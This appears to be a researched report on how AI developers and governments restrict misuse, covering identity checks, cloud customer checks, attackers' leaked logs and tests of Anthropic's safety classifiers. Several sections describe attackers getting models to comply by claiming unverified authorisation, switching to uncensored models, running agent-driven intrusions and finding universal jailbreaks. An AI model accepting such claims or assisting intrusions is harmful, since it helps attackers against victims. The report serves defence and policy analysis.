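These details may not reveal who controls the organisation. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that businesses from China and other restricted regions continued to get access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Such a subsidiary has a real name, address and registration number, so it can supply everything on the list. The check works against it only if somebody also finds out who owns it.

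Criminals already attack identity checks at other online services. Anthropic reports that an actor it calls GTG-50020 automated the opening of accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, including identity verification, and stored the verified accounts for later use. In another scheme, victims completed a genuine check, and the actor then took over their verified sessions and copied their documents. Anthropic's own checks may be harder to defeat. OpenAI now requires a physical login credential in its trusted access programme, which gives some protection against such takeovers because a stolen password is no longer enough.

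Programmes like this can also require applicants to explain why they need a capability. In biology, a classifier often can't tell a beneficial purpose from a harmful one, and Anthropic argues that safe access will require information about the account and its institution, as well as stored records that would reveal misuse. Applicants then have to show that they are legitimate, instead of the developer having to spot dangerous users among everybody else.

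Even careful vetting can fail, because people with good credentials can have harmful purposes. One of the two undergraduates in the Chinese-speaking group that searched for zero-days had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. A reviewer looking for security research experience could have found some in both cases.

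In biology, the applicant may not know the purpose of the work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, and some learned the truth only when promoted into an inner circle. Scientists in that position could answer every question honestly and still pass the vetting. Checking who funds the research and where it takes place would be more useful, and those details also raised suspicion in the chikungunya case.

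Vetted accounts still have an advantage over ordinary ones. A vetted user who misuses the model puts their real name and often their employer's reputation at risk, and can't replace either as easily as an email address. This deters people with careers to protect, but does much less to deter somebody whose employer or government wants the harmful work done.

The strictest approach is to release a model only to organisations that the developer has chosen. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and then with Mythos 5. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against either model, although it has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories against publicly available models. Together with GTG-50020's failure to reach a pre-release model, this is some evidence that limiting access to a few chosen customers is harder to get around than a ban.

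The evidence is limited, however, because a patient intelligence service might succeed where one criminal actor failed. Anthropic also reports that groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. Adding organisations to the list lets more defenders use the model, but it also gives attackers more targets, each with its own staff and software. An attacker who can't get past Anthropic's defences may look for the organisation with the weakest ones.

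### Identity checks for companies that rent out computers

AI developers can check only their own customers, but companies that rent out servers could check many of the people developers miss. On January 19, 2021, an executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. A second order, in October 2023, added duties on the training of AI models.

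*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule to implement both orders. It described a problem much like the one AI developers face. Foreign hackers rented American servers, used them in an attack and quickly moved to new ones, sometimes through foreign resellers that might not know who their customers were. Cloud companies usually collected an email address and a payment method before opening an account, but had no uniform standard.

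Under the proposal, American providers would have to verify their foreign customers' identities, keep records and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The Commerce Secretary could restrict accounts for a person with a pattern of abuse, or for people in a country where abuse was common. A provider with good security practices could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

The proposal would also require providers to report to the department when a foreign person used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. According to *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, this requirement would include training done on a foreign person's behalf.

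A cloud provider could help catch people whom an AI developer can't identify. The virology platform and the bird flu researcher both reached Claude through servers in the United States. Anthropic saw traffic from an American server, but under the proposal the company that rented out the server would have had a verified name for a foreign customer. A provider may also be the only company with a record of somebody who rents processors to run an open-weight model, since the model's developer isn't involved. If a banned user switches AI companies but keeps the same servers, the cloud provider still has the same customer.

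The provider would usually have the customer's name but no evidence of misuse, because it doesn't routinely monitor what customers do on rented machines. The AI developer would usually have the evidence without the name. For the checks to work well, one company would have to share what it knows with the other, or both would have to tell the authorities. The checks would also miss anyone who owned the hardware they used. The Malian surveillance platform ran on the intelligence service's premises, and a China-based researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences also ran a separate model on an internal network.

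Critics of the rule doubted that it would catch the most dangerous hackers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, gave the example of Volt Typhoon in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). These Chinese state hackers used valid accounts and careful security to stay hidden for a long time in the networks of American critical infrastructure. ITIF argued that identity checks might not have stopped them and might take resources away from detecting attacks. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, called the rule far too broad and said the government had offered no substantial evidence that it would work.

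The trade group was right to ask for evidence, though it had an interest in opposing the checks because its members would have had to pay for them. The Volt Typhoon example applies best to state hackers with time and money. Resellers, by contrast, depend on cheap accounts that they can replace quickly, so their costs would rise if every replacement required another convincing identity, even if some of the false identities passed. Some customers would move to foreign cloud companies, as businesses warned the department when it first asked for comments in 2021.

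The 2024 rule appears never to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, though the entry is based on a March 2025 copy of the document. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, the original basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks for foreign customers were based separately on the 2021 order.

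The US government has since used its control over chip exports to require a narrower kind of customer check. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes 2025 guidance under which a company might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knew the chips would be used to train AI models for Chinese customers. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes licence conditions that require chip recipients to use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely.

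A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), came into force on November 19, 2026. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that use advanced chips subject to US export controls. Companies need a licence to supply such chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to businesses headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from those countries, which addresses the subsidiaries that a registration number alone would not expose.

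Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power used in export law. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are commonly used for AI. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to the businesses concerned have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

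The new rule is too recent to have shown results. It could slow the development of Chinese models that a banned user might otherwise turn to, but it does not replace the 2024 proposal. It applies to companies that need hundreds of chips, while a hacker or a reseller may need only an ordinary server, and it does not require anyone to identify who rented the server a banned user came back through.

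### What the checks cost honest users

More identity checks mean more companies hold copies of people's documents. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that when Anthropic introduced its checks in April 2026, some users worried about how it would store and use their data. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data, and that Persona holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic's staff can look at the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

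These promises address misuse by the companies themselves, but identity documents can also be stolen. In Anthropic's report, GTG-50020 copied documents from people while they were going through an identity check, and the Russian espionage group took hundreds of thousands of national identity records. Stolen documents may help other people pass checks in false names. The risk of theft is a reason to limit the checks to capabilities that could do serious harm, and to delete the documents once they are no longer needed.

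Identity checks can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic doesn't accept temporary paper IDs, which could exclude someone who has lost a passport or has only temporary papers after fleeing a country. People can try again or use a form to ask for help, but those without an acceptable document may still have no way to pass.

Scientists in unsupported countries face a higher barrier, because proving who they are does not make them eligible. Anthropic says the people in its biology cases are working scientists, and it doesn't claim they intended harm. One used Claude to study venoms in search of painkillers and antidepressants. The work could also have produced paralysing agents, but the stated reason for the ban was that the researcher had evaded the regional restriction.

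A researcher with a harmless project in the same country must also either go without Claude or use a reseller. Regional bans therefore push some honest researchers to the same resellers as the dangerous users Anthropic most wants to find, which makes those users harder to identify. Letting individual scientists in these countries apply for trusted access could reduce this problem, but Anthropic would have to judge institutions it can't easily inspect, in countries whose governments may be able to compel researchers to share what they learn.

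Zero data retention protects privacy but makes enforcement harder. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons not to let an AI company keep their requests. The virology platform had the same protection, and its scientists still benefited from it after the ban. Knowing which business holds the contract helps little if that business serves dozens of other people and the developer keeps no record of what they ask.

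Anthropic's 30-day retention period reduces the problem for its strongest models, though it somewhat disadvantages customers with confidential work. Another option is to offer zero retention only to businesses that verify their users and keep records that investigators can request when there are signs of abuse. The 2024 cloud proposal would have similarly required foreign resellers to verify their customers. A hospital could probably meet such a condition because it knows its staff, but a reseller that sells anonymous access would have to give up its business to do so.

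## What attackers' own records show about their choice of models

An AI developer can usually see only what people ask its own models. An attacker who uses several companies' models may keep the settings, commands and conversations for all of them on one server. In 2026 security researchers found several such servers open to the internet, usually because the attacker had made a mistake. These cases were not chosen by AI developers, so they are a useful check on the ones Anthropic chose to publish.

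### One operator and several models

The most detailed record comes from Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which described a single operator in July 2026. The operator, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model ran through Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that lets a model carry out commands by itself, and the operator gave it orders over Telegram. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which put the operator's whole workspace online, including API keys, target lists, attack scripts and the agent's session logs.

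In a session on May 7, 2026, the agent appears to have worked alone after the operator set the task. It began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations to scan. The attack failed because of how the target was set up. The agent then compared ten families of products, searched for published attack code and settled on n8n, a popular program for automating office work. It found 25,209 n8n systems in China, sampled about 100 and checked roughly 40. Three ran a vulnerable version, but none had the settings the attack required.

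The autonomous phase therefore compromised nothing, and all the confirmed damage came from attacks the operator carried out by hand. The operator stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a remote access product, and ran commands on 11 servers hosting Marimo, a programming tool. The operator tried to attack more than 460 targets, some by hand and some through the agent. The number of victims may be higher, because the operator had deleted a list of further targets before Unit 42 found the server.

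Unit 42 concludes that such autonomous attacks are viable and that these failed only narrowly. That is reasonable as a warning, since other targets could have had weaker settings. The agent also did in minutes what Unit 42 estimates would have taken hundreds of hours by hand, but it did not break into any of its targets.

The operator had also set up two American programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and used both through a proxy service that made the requests harder to trace. Unit 42 recovered ten Claude Code entries from three sessions. They contain checks on which model was running, connection tests and one request to install software. The operator never asked Claude for help with an attack in these sessions, although some retellings of the case say that Claude refused to help.

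Codex is harder to judge because the operator had limited the storage of Codex's responses, and Unit 42 recovered no conversations. However, the operator had given Codex full access to folders used for developing attacks, and Unit 42 noticed that these folders correlated with the campaigns that succeeded. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. After further attempts, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign.

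Unit 42 thinks the safeguards on Western models probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek. OpenAI's refusals make this plausible, but the Claude entries are not further evidence for it. The operator was also trying several other Chinese models, so price or convenience may have mattered as much. Codex might have helped with some of the attacks that worked, since OpenAI does not claim to have refused every request. If so, Codex contributed to the thefts despite having stronger safeguards than DeepSeek, which contributed only to the failed attacks.

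DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but the operator used DeepSeek's own online service instead of running a copy, so DeepSeek could have refused the requests or banned the account, as OpenAI did. This kind of displacement depends on one provider having weaker controls than another, and would shrink if the weaker provider improved its controls.

### How often the models refused

Cisco's threat research group, Talos, studied a larger set of attackers. It collected prompt logs (records of what users typed) from computers running Claude Code, Codex, the code editor Cursor or Google's Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had accidentally exposed the logs and mostly used closed models.

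Talos calls its collection of logs significant but doesn't give its size or a refusal rate. It says that most of the attackers got the models to comply and that none needed a sophisticated jailbreak. Often, attackers only had to say, without proof, that their work was legitimate. The individual cases are more mixed.

| Operation | How the AI responded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novice building a tool to flood websites with traffic | Built the basic tool, then objected repeatedly | The novice already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
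| Bulk email to people who had probably never signed up | Compared the plan to phishing, then dropped the objection | A working platform with many faults |
| Spanish speaker attacking apps inside Telegram | Refused, but a second, uncensored model complied | Theft of a database with more than 1,300 users |
| Hephaestus, a toolkit for unattended break-ins | Showed little or no sign of refusing | Several compromises, mainly in Southeast Asia |
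| Brazilian Portuguese speaker testing websites, perhaps partly for clients | Refused some attacks and carried out others | About 1.9 million password guesses, none successful |
| Chinese speaker targeting camera and AI services | Took more than 4,200 actions | Access to camera recordings, but a failed server break-in |

For some operations, the logs don't show whether a model refused anything. Talos recovered no conversations from a French speaker who used AI-built software to collect data from 54 systems. A Turkish speaker had up to 582 hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency, but the recovered conversations are about ordinary server maintenance.

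The timing of a refusal mattered as much as the refusal itself. The novice with the Android TVs already had a basic tool when the model began refusing requests. The refusals could then delay only repairs and improvements, which they did because the novice understood little of the code and needed the model for every fix. Experienced attackers depended less on any single answer and got more from the models, including help with finding zero-days. Refusals may therefore be most effective against the attackers who could do the least damage.

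The assurances that persuaded models were often claims that somebody could have checked, such as that the attacker owned a server or had permission to test it. In some cases the model requested proof but could not verify the reply. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that the models also have to serve people who look for security flaws for a living. Developers can check claims of ownership or permission in advance through trusted access programmes.

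### Groups that combined Claude with DeepSeek

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four more groups, all of which had left their AI infrastructure open on web servers. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, the groups were active between May and August. They relied largely on versions of Claude and also used DeepSeek's models.

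A group working in Spanish and English compromised at least 15 health care organisations in Argentina. It combined two Claude models with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and had one agent direct each attack while another carried it out. A Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia. It mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, through a proxy service in China, and kept other AI tools as a fallback. The other two groups, one Russian-speaking and one Indonesian-speaking, were less skilled and used publicly available tools, but they still broke into several targets. The Indonesian-speaking group's victims included government sites in Indonesia and Bangladesh.

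All four groups got around the models' safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing, much as Talos had found. They almost always did this with older models, which independently supports Anthropic's report that attackers had mostly misused its less capable models. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told WIRED that cost was one reason, and that legitimate users also give as much work as they can to older models. He added that protections differ between models, even within one company. A developer that puts its best filters only on its newest model therefore leaves its cheaper, older models easier to misuse. It could fix this by extending the filters to those models or retiring them.

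*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that the main barrier to scaling up such attacks is the token budget, rather than engineering. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies usually charge. Bans can strain that budget if an attacker has to keep buying new accounts, but less so if somebody else pays for the accounts. Talos found signs that some attackers were using companies' compromised accounts.

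Attackers can also keep their software and change the model behind it. CrowdStrike has tracked several uses of ARTEX, an open-source framework that divides an attack among AI agents. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign that stole data from financial institutions. According to Bot Mutiny, the attacker also used Claude agents. From October 17, 2026, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on DeepSeek, and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

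*AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine of them. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, and at that volume a cheap model is attractive regardless of its safeguards.

Five months earlier, the agent in Zhuhai had used DeepSeek and had not broken into anything. Better models may explain part of the difference, but Vapor Panda's operators also stepped in at important decisions. For one Greek government target, they gave the agent login keys that still worked, taken from a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory. An agent needs much less ability of its own when it has a stolen key and an experienced supervisor.

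An AI company's software can also run on another company's model. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), from the security company Hunt.io, describes intruders who broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and into two companies in Taiwan. The intruders used Claude Code to execute commands and DeepSeek V4 Pro for the reasoning. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models. If the intruders did so, Anthropic may never have received their requests, in which case banning them from Claude would have had little effect on the operation.

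### Why attackers switch, and why some stay

Only one of these cases shows an attacker being refused by one model, switching to another and then succeeding. The Spanish speaker in Talos's logs spent a long time trying to persuade the first model, then moved to an uncensored one that did the work quickly. Any loss of capability from switching did not prevent the theft. The Zhuhai case includes refusals and a preference for DeepSeek, but it is unclear whether the refusals came first.

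The groups that stayed with Claude are evidence in the other direction. The Chinese-speaking group in CrowdStrike's report already had DeepSeek, which required no proxy, yet it used Claude through one and worked around Claude's safeguards. Its reasons are not on record, but it probably went to that trouble because Claude did the job better. If so, a lasting ban would have hindered the group, although it could have continued with DeepSeek.

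Attackers have recently succeeded with both proprietary and open-source AI tools. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes thefts from four organisations. In December, *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026) reported CrowdStrike's finding that one hacker had breached three organisations in five days with open-source AI tools. The choice of model may make little difference to whether an experienced hacker succeeds against ordinary targets.

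Chinese state groups may turn to DeepSeek even without being banned from other models. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) covers research by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, which found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for mundane tasks and to develop advanced malware. OODA Loop's article of the same title reports that TeamT5 could not always identify the model used, but found that DeepSeek's models were generally popular with hackers.

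A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the effect of AI from that of new orders or more staff. It also doesn't show that controls on American models pushed the groups to DeepSeek, because some may have started there and never wanted another model. For those groups, an American developer's controls would matter only if its models were good enough to be worth the trouble of getting past them.

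Less skilled criminals can buy a ready-made service instead of choosing a model. The security company ThreatDown (2026) found that most of these services are jailbroken mainstream models behind a new interface, resold access to legitimate services, or frauds whose sellers take the money and disappear. Models that criminals had trained from scratch were extremely rare, although the services' names suggest purpose-built criminal AI. SecDev's *The New Attack Surface* similarly describes the best-known services as repackaged or lightly modified mainstream models, and adds that more capable groups tend to jailbreak commercial models themselves or run open ones on their own machines.

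This dependence gives developers some power over the criminal market, because closing a service's accounts cuts off all its customers, just as closing a reseller's accounts does. The operator can look for another supplier, but has to rebuild and test the product while customers wait.

A service built on an open-weight model does not have this weakness, and many such models are available. Alger (2026) reports that ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". These models had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Many of the downloads were probably automatic or harmless, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of criminals. But someone whose request was refused by a closed model could quickly find an alternative.

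### Who leaves a server open

Exposed servers overrepresent careless attackers, since a disciplined intelligence service may leave none open. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) says that Vapor Panda's server exposed its files only intermittently, so researchers could easily have missed it. The known cases are also few compared with the number of attackers. Nicole's *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike tracked 26 attackers using AI agents in 30 days.

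Neither the Zhuhai operator's records nor Talos's sample can be used to estimate what share of attackers prefer which model. The Zhuhai operator limited what Codex stored and emptied some folders after use, but the agent running DeepSeek then exposed everything that was left. Researchers could therefore reconstruct the DeepSeek attacks in detail but learned almost nothing about the operator's use of Codex. Talos's sample may instead overrepresent closed models, because Talos looked for logs from tools that mostly connect to them.

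Most of these findings come from companies that sell protection against hackers, which benefit when attackers seem formidable and AI developers' safeguards seem weak. Unit 42 recommends Palo Alto Networks' products in the same article as its findings, and Hunt.io ends its article by offering a demonstration. Biasini, of Cisco, which sells security products, advised companies to build their own safeguards and not to trust the models'. The details these companies report are more reliable than their general warnings, especially when the details weaken the company's own argument, as when Unit 42 reported that its autonomous attacker had failed every time.

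Researchers could also use these finds to estimate how much misuse a developer catches. Suppose they discover 20 campaigns that used one company's model, and the company had already banned the accounts behind 15 of them. If the 20 were a random sample, the company would be catching about three quarters of all campaigns. If it had banned the accounts behind 300 campaigns in total, the true number of campaigns would then be about 400 (300 ÷ 0.75).

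OpenAI would pass this test in the Zhuhai case, assuming that it linked the right account to the campaign, because it acted before Unit 42 told it anything. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic had already banned the four groups in CrowdStrike's report, and the company gave WIRED no comment before publication. One success is too few to estimate how often developers catch attackers, and even a large sample would probably make their detection look better than it is. Attackers who forget to close a server are likely to make mistakes with their accounts too, so a developer should find them more easily than it finds careful ones.

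## How well classifiers hold, in tests and in use

Many attackers in the exposed logs got help by saying they had permission, a claim the model had to accept or reject. A classifier is a separate program that scores the text and does not reply, so an attacker has less opportunity to influence it through conversation. Anthropic first built its strongest classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, and now uses similar ones against hacking.

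### From written rules to a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains these filters. The company starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted topics, the filter would block too many harmless questions.

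A language model without safety training then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software makes more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known kinds of jailbreak. Another model invents new attacks. The researchers add a lot of harmless text and train a Claude model to tell harmful text from harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

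The 2025 system had two filters. One checked the request before Claude answered. The other checked the answer as Claude wrote it, estimating after every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. The system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. During testing, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, and one tester's apparent success turned out to rely on this error.

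A filter with a low threshold catches more harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones, and a high threshold does the reverse. Anthropic's researchers often fix the rate of false alarms first. In several tests they set the threshold so that a filter would refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. A robustness result therefore holds only for a particular threshold. A company whose customers complain about refusals could weaken its filter by raising the threshold, without retraining it.

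### Why most flagged requests are innocent

If misuse is rare, even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless exchanges. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million exchanges with a model are attempts to get help with a weapon, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of these attempts and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of the other exchanges. It then catches 95 attempts and flags about 5,000 harmless exchanges, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are correct.

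In general, if *b* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, the probability that a flagged exchange is harmful is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Catching every attempt would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct, because the 5,000 false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000.

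These numbers are invented, and the true share of misuse is not public. But the calculation shows why a developer should not ban a user over a single alarm. The developer can instead refuse the request, pass it to a weaker model or have an investigator look at the account, all of which do less harm if the alarm is false.

Information about customers can make the filter's alarms more likely to be correct. If the same filter screened a group of suspicious accounts in which one exchange in 100 was harmful, about 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct, assuming the false-alarm rate stayed the same. That rate would be higher among virologists, whose harmless questions look much more like dangerous ones.

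### What paid attackers could break

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use to a person without expertise, who would need reliable help with many steps and could not tell whether an answer was wrong.

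The testers spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours on the task. None of them got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required answers about as detailed as the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six.

However, this version, which people had spent thousands of hours attacking, refused far more harmless requests than later ones did. The researchers then trained a more practical version with a tolerable refusal rate, and tested it automatically on jailbreaks kept out of its training. With the classifiers, Claude refused more than 95 per cent of these attempts, compared with 14 per cent without them. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7 per cent.

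A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that people had broken a later system built on the 2025 design. The paper also tested three replacements, using eight target questions. The table counts an attack as a serious break if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks that answered all eight questions | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
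|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | None by paid testers | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system evaluates each answer together with the question that led to it. A first check, which uses very little compute, monitors the model's internal activity in every exchange and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a full classifier. This is a practical way to deal with rare misuse, because the first check can raise many false alarms when each leads only to a closer look, not a refusal. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious break, which took 30 hours.

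The new design clearly needs much less computing than the old one. A company might be tempted to drop a filter that adds a quarter to its computing, but it could easily keep one that adds about a thirtieth of that. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 rate of 0.38 per cent, but most of that improvement came before the new design, since their own version of the old one had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent.

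It is less certain that the final system is harder to break. At the old system's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds.

The results depend heavily on who attacks the classifiers. No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the two filters in sequence, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A state weapons programme could probably recruit people at least as good as these experts.

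An attack that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of attack that had worked on the older filters and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered difficult science questions under each. Its score fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack and to 49 per cent under the other. The gap between the two scores suggests that some attacks weaken the model much less than others, and the researchers expect attackers to find better ones.

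### Ten minutes, then seven hours

All the researchers behind these two papers worked at or with Anthropic. The best independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system in ten minutes. Finding one in the later system took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

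That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) compared only two unnamed systems, in one of the best-defended areas of misuse. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, makes the result sound more general than it is by describing it as an improvement between model generations. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems, and that jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology.

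AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these attacks obtained was nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's answers, so developers cannot count on the loss of ability that Anthropic measured.

Seven hours would hardly delay a government laboratory, but AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. A real attacker would also have to avoid being banned during that time, whereas official testers usually work with the developer's knowledge. A filter that takes hours to break gives the developer time to notice the attempt, provided that the developer keeps records and acts on them.

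Testing can strengthen the filters. AISI reported that its 2025 biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks, and that it helped developers fix such problems. In February 2026, AISI showed that attacks on even the best-defended systems can be automated. The hours an expert needs to break a system are now a less reliable measure of its safety, because an attack that takes a person a day to develop may later need little human work.

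In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's testers had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. The earlier seven-hour result concerned biology, so the shorter time doesn't mean that filters had got worse. Six hours may even be an improvement for hacking, where AISI had generally found weaker protection.

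AISI also found that, in a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's general ability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted. The amount of work the developer had put into the model's defences mattered most. A more capable model is therefore not automatically safer, and its developer has to keep improving its filters.

AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so somebody will eventually offer the same ability without safeguards. Strong filters on the best models delay this and give governments and defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". By this standard, a filter can be worthwhile even if people sometimes break it, but only if somebody uses the extra time to prepare.

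### Fable's first months on sale

Anthropic put its filters to a harder test in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 to the public. In the model's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, Anthropic said that Fable 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced malicious actors. It judged that the filters meant to prevent the model's use for hacking were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

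Someone claimed almost immediately to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak and pointed to its extensive testing. But according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, after a US government export-control directive. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted the controls. When the models returned around July 1, Fable had a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

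That figure applies to one known technique and can't be used to predict how the filter would handle an unknown one. Even for the known technique, a success rate of 1 per cent would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success after 69 independent attempts. Some attackers try that often. Anthropic describes an AI laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to try to extract its hidden reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory then ran a larger campaign using what had worked. A developer can't rely on blocking 99 attempts in 100 unless it also detects the blocked attempts and closes the account.

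Anthropic's next *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1. In a test based on old flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote working attack code in 245 of 250 attempts, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 131. Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it could not verify, the weakness that attackers in the Talos logs had used. These results show how much now depends on the classifiers, which have to stop more if the model itself is easier to persuade.

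Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially every example in Anthropic's test of harmful hacking requests. On most of the company's products, a flagged request goes to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives hackers no more help than that model does. The company had found no jailbreak of the highest severity, and said that breaking the classifiers was extremely difficult but not impossible. It had said nearly the same in June, shortly before the US government intervened, so this judgement deserves less weight than the test results.

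Anthropic tries to help defenders more than attackers by allowing some kinds of work and not others. Fable 5.1 will search for flaws in source code, the text programmers write, but not in finished programs. Attackers often have only the finished program, while the people who maintain software usually have the source. The rule is sensible, but it relies on a guess about the user, so it blocks honest researchers who test products without access to the source and lets through attackers who study open-source software.

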